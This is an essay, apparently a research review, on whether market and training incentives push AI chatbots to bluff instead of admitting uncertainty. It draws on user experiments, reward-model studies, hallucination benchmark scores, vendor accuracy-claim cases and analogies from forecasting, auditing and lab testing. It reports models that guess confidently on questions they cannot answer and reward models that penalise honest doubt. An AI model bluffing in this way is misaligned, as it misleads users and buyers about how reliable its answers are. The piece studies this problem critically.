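Even feedback had a limited effect. In the first experiment, the unhelpful chatbot gave four wrong answers in a row and still persuaded participants 61% of the time in the fifth conversation, on a question they had been unsure about. This is a serious problem for Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, which depends on users noticing every hallucination.

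Research on human advisers has had similar results. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone found that people preferred an overconfident financial adviser to a more moderate, better calibrated one, and thought the overconfident adviser knew more. They called this tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge the "confidence heuristic".

A visible track record can reverse people's preference for confidence. In 2008, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to choose between two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Without other information, people believed the more confident witness. After learning how well each witness's confidence had matched the facts on other points, they favoured the better calibrated one. A witness who had been unsure about a claim that proved wrong could keep more credibility than one who had been certain.

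In a 2013 study, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that when people could see how accurate advisers had been, they gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When that information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's performance record. If AI users behave similarly, a system that bluffs would win their trust and also make them less likely to do the checks that would expose it.

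Findings about human advisers may understate the problem with AI. In Jones and colleagues' final experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

### How to express doubt

"I don't know" is only one way to express uncertainty, and probably one of the least popular. In 11 studies published by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons in 2018, participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, but not to advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. An adviser who says "there is a 70% chance of rain" still sounds like an expert, because the uncertainty seems to come from the weather, whereas "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" suggests that the adviser hasn't checked.

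In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast with AI. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For some people, the engine began some of its answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but…". For others, it used an impersonal version, like "It's not clear, but…".

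| What participants saw | Their own accuracy | Their accuracy where the AI was wrong | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 63.9% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| Some "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| Some "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74.2% | 64.7% | – |

The first-person wording improved people's accuracy most but made them least keen to use the system. The impersonal wording did not make them less keen, but its effect on accuracy was too small to be statistically reliable. One possible reason for these differences is that about 21% of participants who saw the first-person wording attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal wording.

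Kim and colleagues placed the expressions of doubt at random, regardless of whether the answers were right. The doubts still improved accuracy, which makes sense with an AI that is wrong half the time, since almost any prompt to be more careful is useful. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, random doubts would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows the value of targeting more clearly. Its 210 participants judged from an AI's message alone whether it had picked the right puzzle piece. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the researchers had the AI describe each piece precisely and express doubt about moves they knew to be wrong, participants accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones. But when the model's own uncertainty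 determined which moves it expressed doubt about, participants deferred to those doubts without making better decisions. That uncertainty was barely better than chance at picking out errors, a calibration problem that a vendor cannot fix with better phrasing.

AI answers may be more persuasive when they sound moderately confident than when they sound certain. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 people in which detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers were less likely to make people reverse their position.

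A partial answer may also be easier to accept than none. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared responses to requests that an AI might refuse on policy grounds, and found that users reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. People may judge a lack of knowledge differently from a rule against answering, but a bank's chatbot could try something similar by explaining how transfer fees usually work and referring only the question of the exact amount to staff.

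### From ratings to training

Users' ratings can shape a model even if nobody leaves. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a separate reward model to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment had supplied the choices, the chatbot would have learned to guess.

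There is evidence of such a bias in real preference data. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of uncertainty the lowest score. In the human choices used to train such models, expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the rejected responses than in the chosen ones. People disliked hedging, so models are pushed towards plain assertions, which can mislead just as well as emphatic ones when they are false.

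*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by attaching confidence scores to pairs of responses. When the worse response had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than without the scores.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy in picking the right answer still fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty. A correction reduced this bias in every model tested. The corrected models still preferred direct answers when they could already tell right answers from wrong ones, so developers can stop penalizing doubt without teaching a model to hedge everything.

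When developers optimise for approval, other honest behaviours suffer as well as abstention. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same OpenAI model several sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, that version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. But participants rated it lower than the default for both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

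Those participants were reacting to disagreement, not to "I don't know", and may have disliked the tone of the disagreement. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they could not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. But a developer who chose between the two versions on ratings alone would have released the less reliable one.

### Would users actually leave?

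There appears to be no published field data on whether people stop using a commercial chatbot because it declines to answer more often. AI companies could test this by giving randomly chosen customers a more cautious version and comparing their renewal rate with that of other customers. Some may have done so without publishing the results.

Self-reports suggest that many users tolerate errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in chatbots, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who get news through AI. All of them preferred it to going directly to a publisher, although they knew its answers were imperfect, but they still relied on established outlets for important stories. The samples are small and self-selected,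 but users seem to value convenience over accuracy except when the stakes are high.

This division between casual and serious use explains much of the apparent conflict between the experiments. Someone who asks a free chatbot an idle question is much like Nahar and colleagues' participants, with nothing to lose and no prospect of learning the truth. Xing's worry is most plausible in such cases. A bank that audits its chatbot's answers and reimburses customers for errors is closer to the players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, who saw each result and paid for their mistakes. Such a buyer has good reason to prefer the system that bluffs less, even if the bank's customers rate it lower.

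How often a system says "I don't know" matters too, but nobody has tested the 30% rate in Xing's prediction. Nahar and colleagues tested rates only up to 22%. Raising the rate from 11% to 22% had no significant effect on people's overall rating of the system, though it removed most of the benefit of giving a reason. Each participant spent only about 17 minutes on the study, and irritation might build up over months of use.

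These experiments also gave participants nowhere to turn but their own research when the AI declined to answer or expressed doubt. A customer whose question goes straight to a competent employee still gets an answer, and may hardly mind that it came from a person. None of these studies tested such a handoff, which is the most relevant form of abstention for a company with staff to take over.

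## Whether buyers can see the difference: scores, labels and accuracy claims

A bank that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has good reason to buy a cautious one, but it first has to find out which chatbots are cautious. Every vendor will claim that its product is reliable, and a demonstration with easy questions won't show which products guess at hard ones instead of saying "I don't know".

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described what can go wrong in such a market. His main example was used cars. Sellers know which cars are lemons (bad ones) but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low, and some withdraw. The average car is then worse, so buyers lower their offers and more good cars leave the market. In the extreme case, only lemons are left.

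The bank example from earlier shows how this applies to AI. Per 100 questions, a chatbot that handed off the 20 hardest was worth $752 to the bank, one that answered everything was worth $552, and using only staff was worth $400. The bank should therefore pay up to $352 for the first chatbot and $152 for the second. If it cannot tell them apart and half the vendors sell the first kind, it should pay no more than $252 for either. If only one vendor in ten sells the first kind, that limit falls to $172.

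Careful AI vendors may survive this better than the owners of good used cars, because answering 100 questions may cost them far less than $172. But vendors can change their product, which used-car owners mostly can't, and they have little reason to make it more cautious if doing so costs money and doesn't raise the price. Careful systems are therefore more likely to never get built than to leave the market.

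### An experiment with lemons

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people choose between AI systems when some are lemons. Their 330 participants judged 30 cases, deciding whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could judge each case themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%, while the researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. Each right answer earned a 10 pence bonus.

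Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the lemons also had high scores. The last group also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which exposed every lemon. The researchers tested this full disclosure only in a market with nine lemons.

The table gives the chance that a delegated decision was right, calculated from the experiment's design. The middle column assumes that people picked a system with a high accuracy score.

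| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy scores | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | – |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | – |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

With six lemons, delegating was worthwhile only when participants could see the scores. The scores helped participants choose better systems but did not make them delegate more often. Participants who saw scores earned the equivalent of 1.2 extra right answers in every ten cases with three lemons, and 0.8 with six. With nine lemons, the gain from scores was too small to be statistically reliable, while full disclosure added three right answers in ten.

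Experience was a poor substitute for labels. Participants learned after every case whether the decision had been right, but their estimates of how many lemons they faced hardly improved. They guessed too high when lemons were rare and too low when they were common. Even with full disclosure, they delegated only 58% of decisions, although they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time.

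The experiment shows that buyers can benefit from an imperfect label. It had no real sellers and a fixed price, so it doesn't show whether a good label lets a careful vendor charge more. The lemons were also extreme, since a system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is much worse than a coin toss. A chatbot that bluffs is harder to spot because it may be very accurate.

### A score for guessing

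AI buyers have a public measure of bluffing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions covering 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer. Models cannot search for the answers and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A separate model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

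The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each error loses one point, so a model should answer when it is at least 50% sure. The test also produces the hallucination rate described earlier, which treats a partly correct answer like a declined one.

In the first results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly yet had the best main score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

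In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, replaced it with a 3,000-question version. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The table gives hallucination rates on the new version. Effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
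|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Maximum | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The figure for Fable 5.2 is calculated from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which gives the model the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest main score, 67. The difference between those numbers is the share of all questions it got wrong, about 12%, or 57% of the 21% it did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy. The two most accurate models therefore guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly.

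Fable's overall error rate of 12% barely reflects this, because a model that knows a lot has few chances to guess. A model that got 20% of questions right, 12% wrong and declined the rest would have the same error rate but a hallucination rate of only 15%. The hallucination rate can mislead too, because a model can get a low rate by declining almost everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

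A buyer therefore needs to know the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, and apply its own costs to them. Suppose the bank's questions were as hard as these, and it handed declined and partly correct ones to staff. If a right answer were worth $10, a handoff were worth $4 and an error lost $30, Fable would be worth about $466 per 100 questions. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would match that with an accuracy of only 28%, or 49% if the bank had no staff to take over. A buyer who loses almost nothing from an error would get much more value from Fable, because it answers more questions correctly.

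The rates also show how fast developers can change this behaviour. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, was 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the next version's rate was 38 percentage points lower. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, and was also slightly more accurate. The questions changed between some of these tests, but that probably doesn't explain a fall as large as the one from 88% to 4%.

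A low rate on this test is still weak evidence about a particular product. The bank's chatbot would look up fees in the bank's own documents, and its instructions might not encourage it to decline. The test's prompt explicitly asks models to decline, so some models guess despite the request, but those that comply may not decline unprompted. Results also vary by subject. Jackson and colleagues found that the top models in the six fields came from three different developers.

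Developers could also train on the published questions. When the new version came out, models' scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. Models had not yet had a chance to learn the newly published questions, so this result is mainly a baseline. If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it may have been trained on them.

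### What the headline ranking rewards

Many buyers will look only at a model's overall rank. With the weights given earlier, this test contributes up to 15 of the 100 points in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

Consider a model with accuracy A and no wrong answers that is thinking of guessing on one more of N questions. A right guess adds 10/N points. A wrong guess costs 5/(N(1 − A)), because the hallucination rate counts only the questions the model did not get right. If p is the chance of being right, the guess pays when

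p > 1 / (3 − 2A)

At 60% accuracy, the threshold is 56%, compared with zero under a pure accuracy score. The threshold rises with accuracy because there are fewer failures, so each error makes up a larger share of them.

The threshold rises further if the model already makes mistakes. With a hallucination rate of H, it becomes 1 / (1 + 2(1 − A) − H).

| Accuracy | No wrong answers so far | Hallucination rate of 25% | Hallucination rate of 50% |
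|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 43% | 48% |
| 40% | 45% | 51% | 59% |
| 60% | 56% | 65% | 77% |
| 80% | 71% | 87% | never pays |

The bottom right corner shows a flaw in the formula. A model like Fable, with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 declined out of 100, earns 10.04 points. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had declined, its points would fall to 10.00, because its 12 errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right (12 of 20 instead of 12 of 21). The test's main score avoids this by subtracting a fixed penalty for each error.

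The two components discourage wild guesses, and they can affect a model's rank. Cutting the hallucination rate from 59% to 4% at the same accuracy would add 2.75 points to a model's index score. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were only one point apart, at 60 and 59. To gain as much from accuracy, a developer would have to raise it by 27.5 percentage points on this test.

Much of the rest of the index still favours guessing. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions. Models are asked for a confidence score, but only right answers earn points. Most of the coding and science tests also give no credit for declining to answer. In the largest office-work test, a model can abandon a task as impossible, but the instructions say not to do so "to escape difficulty".

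Even a severe rule against hallucinations can leave the incentive to guess in place. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that is not part of the index, gives zero for any task where the response contains a material hallucination. A model that declines the task also gets zero, so it loses nothing by trying. Declining would be the better choice only if a hallucination scored lower than no answer.

Other websites may show the scores in even less detail. Raschka (2026), in a gallery of 110 language models, shows the total index score and a four-category profile. The hallucination rate makes up a fifth of one category, so a reader cannot tell whether a model scores well in that category because it knows a lot or because it rarely guesses.

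### Do careful models win customers?

Developers do not seem to treat a low hallucination rate as a main selling point. The headings of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertise professional output, computer use, efficiency, cybersecurity, safety and price, but not fewer hallucinations or better judgement about when to decline. OpenAI had little reason to mention hallucinations when the rate was 59%. It could advertise a large improvement with its earlier model, but even that did not impress every reviewer. In the French trade press, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that an 83% price increase and security concerns overshadowed the drop in hallucinations.

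Market share data don't clearly show whether buyers reward caution. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Anthropic's models also had some of the lowest hallucination rates in Jackson and colleagues' first results, so buyers could have been rewarding caution. But Menlo attributed the lead largely to coding, and its estimate is not independent because it is a major investor in Anthropic.

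In a 2025 McKinsey survey, nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had suffered negative consequences from inaccurate AI. That does not mean they changed suppliers or knew which supplier's model guessed least. To find out whether buyers favour more cautious models, someone would have to compare the contracts won by similar products with different hallucination rates, or ask buyers to choose between such products at different prices.

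### When the label is false

Buyers can use a score to identify careful vendors only if careless vendors cannot claim the same score. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and reached a settlement with it in September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals had been using its products.

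Hospitals could hardly have checked that figure themselves. To be 95% sure that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000, a hospital would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The word "severe" made checking even harder, because the vendor could decide which errors counted.

Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor. But Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing. Other vendors may still find it worthwhile to exaggerate if the worst consequence is having to correct the claim.

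The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took similar action in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss, and that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. The final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim and to notify customers, but it also imposed no fine.

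This claim would have been much easier to check than the one from Pieces, because a hundred texts of known origin are enough to tell 98% accuracy from 53%. Buyers can expose large exaggerations with small tests of their own, but they need auditors or regulators to check claims about rare errors.

Vendors can also mislead buyers with a claim that is true in a narrow sense. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, its legal research tool. Researchers at Stanford and Yale tested it and two rival tools from Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only the linked citations, not the correctness of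 the answers. A link to a real case would satisfy that promise even if the case did not support the lawyer's argument.

All three tools did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, which hallucinated on 43% of questions. But their hallucination rates don't show a large difference in how often they answered accurately. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of all questions, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, compared with only about 20% for Ask Practical Law AI. Most of Ask Practical Law AI's other replies were incomplete, a category that included declining to answer. Excluding incomplete replies, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

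Thomson Reuters at first refused to give the researchers access to its main legal research tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It granted access after they published their first results, and the researchers found that the tool hallucinated on 33% of questions.

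## What older markets for expert judgement show

Companies bought judgement they could not check long before they bought AI. Forecasters, auditors, laboratories and surgeons have all had to choose whether to admit or hide doubt, and researchers have measured what they did depending on who paid them and what rules applied. Two economics studies help explain the results.

### Why a reputation makes experts bluff

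Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, modelled a manager who asks an expert a question with two possible answers. Competent experts learn the right answer if the question is answerable, but not otherwise. Incompetent experts never learn anything, including whether the question was answerable. The manager then judges the expert's competence, and in the simplest version the expert cares only about that judgement.

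Suppose 60% of experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. If everyone were honest, competent experts would say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions (36% of all cases), and incompetent experts would say it to every question (40%). A manager who hears "I don't know" should then put the chance that the expert is competent at 36/76, or 47%.

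If the manager checks every answer, a right answer makes the expert look certain to be competent, because in an honest world only competent experts give answers. A wrong answer exposes a bluff, but a competent expert facing an unanswerable question had the same reason to bluff as an incompetent one. The manager can conclude only that the expert didn't know, so the estimate that the expert is competent returns to 47%. Guessing therefore leads to an average estimate of 79% (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 47%), compared with 47% for admitting ignorance. Backus and Little prove that when the manager checks only answers, no expert ever admits ignorance.

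If the manager also learns whether a competent expert could have answered, the result changes and every expert prefers to be honest. A competent expert with an unanswerable question keeps a reputation of 60% by admitting ignorance and falls to zero by guessing. An incompetent expert who admits ignorance looks bad only if the question turns out to be answerable, so their reputation averages 36%. If they guess, it averages 24%, because a guess succeeds only if the question was answerable and the guess was right.

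In this example, all experts are honest as long as no more than half of the questions are answerable. If 70% were, incompetent experts would get 42% from guessing and 18% from admitting ignorance, so some would bluff, though honesty could still be worthwhile for competent ones. In a version where the manager checks only whether questions were answerable and experts care slightly about the decision itself, making more questions answerable can lead to worse decisions, because incompetent experts bluff more and, over some range, the harm from this outweighs the benefit of what competent ones learn.

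The negative result depends on how harshly the manager can judge a wrong answer. If the manager could treat every error as proof of incompetence, experts could sometimes be honest, though not with the numbers above, where a guess would still be worth 60%. Backus and Little argue that such a threat is not credible. For a buyer of AI, it matters more that the experts in the model risk only their reputations. A contract with heavy enough fines for errors can deter guessing even if no one checks whether the question was answerable.

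Such a check would still be useful to the bank. Its reviewers could see whether the documents the chatbot searched contained the fee. If they didn't, a confident answer was a bluff even if it happened to be right, and checking only whether the answer was right would have missed that. Backus and Little point out that economics journals work in a similar way, with referees mostly asking whether the data could reveal the answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

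### Liability compared with reputation

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer often cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Car repairs are a standard example, since a driver may never learn whether the car needed the new part. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested four possible remedies for cheating in such markets, using 936 students in 16 versions of a trading game.

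Each buyer had a problem that needed either a minor or a major service, with equal probability. Sellers posted a price for each service, and buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which one they needed. The seller then learned which service the buyer needed and chose what to provide. A minor service cost the seller 2 points and a major one 6. Solving the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, while an inadequate service was worth nothing. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. Four buyers and four sellers played together for 16 rounds.

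Under liability, sellers had to provide a service that solved the problem. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the service they had provided, even if it was the wrong one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among all four sellers. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that each group achieved.

| Rules for sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
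|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

In theory, verifiability alone should have worked as well as liability, because sellers would choose prices that gave them the same profit on both services. In practice, they almost never did. The most common prices were 6 for the minor service and 8 for the major one, which left profits of 4 and 2. Sellers with these prices earned more by giving everyone the minor service and billing for it honestly. An AI vendor that charges the same for a quick guess as for a carefully checked answer has a similar incentive to give quick guesses, and an accurate log of what the system did would not remove it.

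With no rules, reputation or competition, sellers gave an inadequate service to 53% of the buyers who needed a major one. With reputation, the figure was 56%. Competition raised it to 73%, although it also lowered prices and increased trade. Buyers knew only their own history with a seller, and those with minor problems could not discover that the seller would have cheated them on a major one. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always detected cheating and reputation had a large effect. Users in Iyidogan and Ozkes's model also always detect cheating.

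These figures probably overstate the benefits of liability. The rules of the game made inadequate service impossible, whereas a real vendor can provide it and then dispute the claim. Liability also raised the prices buyers paid, and when sellers under liability also had to compete, their average profit fell below what they would have earned by not trading. The sellers always knew what the buyer needed, so they never had a reason to say "I don't know". Dulleck and colleagues expect liability to encourage too much treatment where experts are unsure and buyers can sue. A chatbot vendor in that position would hand too many questions to staff.

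### Weather forecasting

The Weather Channel, an American cable network and website, earns its money from advertisers and cable companies, so it needs an audience. A forecaster like this can lose viewers by being wrong or by sounding unsure. Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012) quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who said that commercial forecasters rarely predict a 50% chance of rain, because it might seem indecisive.

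*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the channel's forecasts with what happened at 42 US locations over 14 months. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

The missing 50% forecasts appeared further ahead. The table gives the number of times the channel made each forecast.

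| Forecast made | 40% chance | 50% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 799 | 909 | 602 |
| 1 day ahead | 907 | 833 | 877 |
| 3 days ahead | 1,486 | 231 | 720 |
| 8 days ahead | 1,255 | 95 | 4,082 |
| 9 days ahead | 1,348 | 105 | 2,306 |

In the channel's eight-day forecasts, a 60% chance of rain was more than three times as common as a 40% chance, which does not fit Silver's description of forecasters flipping a coin to round 50% up to 60% or down to 40%. These forecasts came from computer models that the channel's staff rarely corrected beyond six days. The probabilities were also far too extreme. Nine days ahead, rain followed between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the channel had forecast. At eight and nine days, giving the average frequency of rain every day would have been more accurate.

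Researchers disagree about why the channel overstated small chances of rain. Bickel and Kim pointed to its software, which adjusted the probability to match a description the forecaster had chosen, such as "isolated thunder", and seemed to treat all chances below 30% as much the same. Silver, in a passage quoted by Econlib, called the bias deliberate. People curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. The channel's Dr. Rose told Silver that the channel would probably be in trouble if its forecasts were unbiased. Both explanations may be right, since a company has little reason to fix software whose errors its customers prefer.

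The channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, report that it believed users would take 50% as a sign that it didn't know. But it rains on only about one day in five at these locations, so a 50% chance is a strong warning.

The study covered nearly 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010 and included two other providers. The taxpayer-funded National Weather Service showed no gap at 50%, and its forecasts were more accurate than the channel's in most comparisons. But it wasn't perfectly candid, since it usually left out chances below 20% and underestimated rain on average. CustomWeather, a private firm that sells forecasts to other companies, also showed no gap at 50% in forecasts up to six days ahead, so private ownership alone doesn't explain the channel's behaviour. Perhaps businesses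 that plan around a forecast are less put off by 50% than television viewers are.

Publishing the evidence did not close the gap. The channel was still avoiding forecasts of 50% in 2010, although Bickel and colleagues thought it could easily change the policy. The amount by which it overstated the chance of rain one day ahead fell in the warm months, from an average of 6.4 percentage points in the first study to 0.6 in the second, but rose in the cool months from 1.4 to 3.2. The studies used different locations, so these differences may not reflect a change in practice.

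A rain forecast is about as easy to check as any expert claim, and viewers find out within a day whether it was right. That feedback still did not make forecasters candid, because viewers resented one kind of error much more than the other and disliked forecasts that sounded unsure.

### Auditing

A company chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts, while the investors and lenders who rely on the audit usually have no contract with the auditor. If the auditor has substantial doubt that the company can survive for about another year, the audit report must include a going-concern warning. (Auditors can also decline to give any opinion for lack of evidence. This is closer to abstention, but there is much more research on the warnings.)

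A warning can frighten lenders and so hasten the failure it describes, so managers have a strong reason to look for a more agreeable auditor. Chee Chow and Steven Rice found in 1982 that American companies changed auditors more often after receiving a qualified opinion, a broader category of unfavourable report. The companies that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion afterwards, which suggests that dismissal threatened auditors more than it benefited clients. But in 2000 Clive Lennox estimated that British companies would have received more unfavourable opinions if they had made the opposite decision about switching, so by that measure shopping for opinions did work.

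Auditors warn about many companies that survive and miss many that fail. In a 2013 review, Elizabeth Carson and colleagues reported that 80% to 90% of American companies with a going-concern warning did not fail in the following year, while 40% to 50% of companies that went bankrupt had received no warning. A warning can still be justified when the company survives, because a lender would want to know about a 15% chance of failure within a year.

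Lawsuits seem to make auditors more willing to warn that a company may fail. Investors who lose money in a bankruptcy often sue the auditor, and Steven Kaplan and David Williams found in 2013 that a prior warning made such suits less likely. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found that after Congress made securities suits harder to bring in 1995, auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that later went bankrupt. With Dasaratha Rama, they later found that warnings before bankruptcy became more common after December 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, came under scrutiny. Other things changed in those years too, but both shifts are what we would expect if the risk of being sued leads auditors to warn more.

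Independent audit committees and disclosure rules make it harder for managers to punish an auditor for a warning they dislike. Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal found in 2003 that auditors were less likely to be dismissed after a new warning if the client's audit committee was more independent of management. Public companies in the United States must also disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one, so investors can see a suspicious dismissal.

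### Prenatal blood tests

Laboratories can screen a fetus for chromosomal conditions such as Down syndrome by testing fragments of DNA from the placenta in the mother's blood. If too little of the DNA in the sample comes from the placenta, the test may be unreliable. The cutoff is often about 4%, and many laboratories report no result, known as a "no-call", when a sample falls below it.

Insurers or patients pay for the test, and doctors usually choose the laboratory. A no-call means an anxious wait and often another blood sample, which laboratories commonly test at no extra charge. A laboratory that reports a no-call therefore bears the cost of further processing and may lose referrals. Published no-call rates range from well under 1% to more than 5%, and companies advertise low ones. Myriad Genetics, for example, has promoted its Prequel test by claiming that about 99.9% of patients get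 a result.

A low rate of tests without a result can reflect a better test or a lower standard for reporting one. Myriad's method improves the test by increasing the share of placental DNA before analysis. But in 2015, Tamara Takoudes and Benjamin Hamar sent blood from women who were not pregnant to five laboratories. Three returned results consistent with a normal female fetus, and the other two reported too little fetal DNA to give a result.

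This is Backus and Little's answerability check in practice. Nobody could have answered the question correctly, so any result was a bluff. Checking ordinary results would have revealed much less, because most pregnancies have no such condition, so a laboratory that always reported "normal" would nearly always be right.

No-calls were also a sign of higher risk. In a 2015 study by Mary Norton and colleagues of nearly 16,000 pregnancies, the test detected all 38 cases of Down syndrome among women who received a result. Another 488 women, about 3%, received none. Of their pregnancies, 2.7% had a chromosomal abnormality, compared with 0.4% in the whole group, and three had Down syndrome. If those three count as missed, the detection rate falls from 100% to 93%, so a laboratory that leaves no-calls out of its figures can overstate its detection rate.

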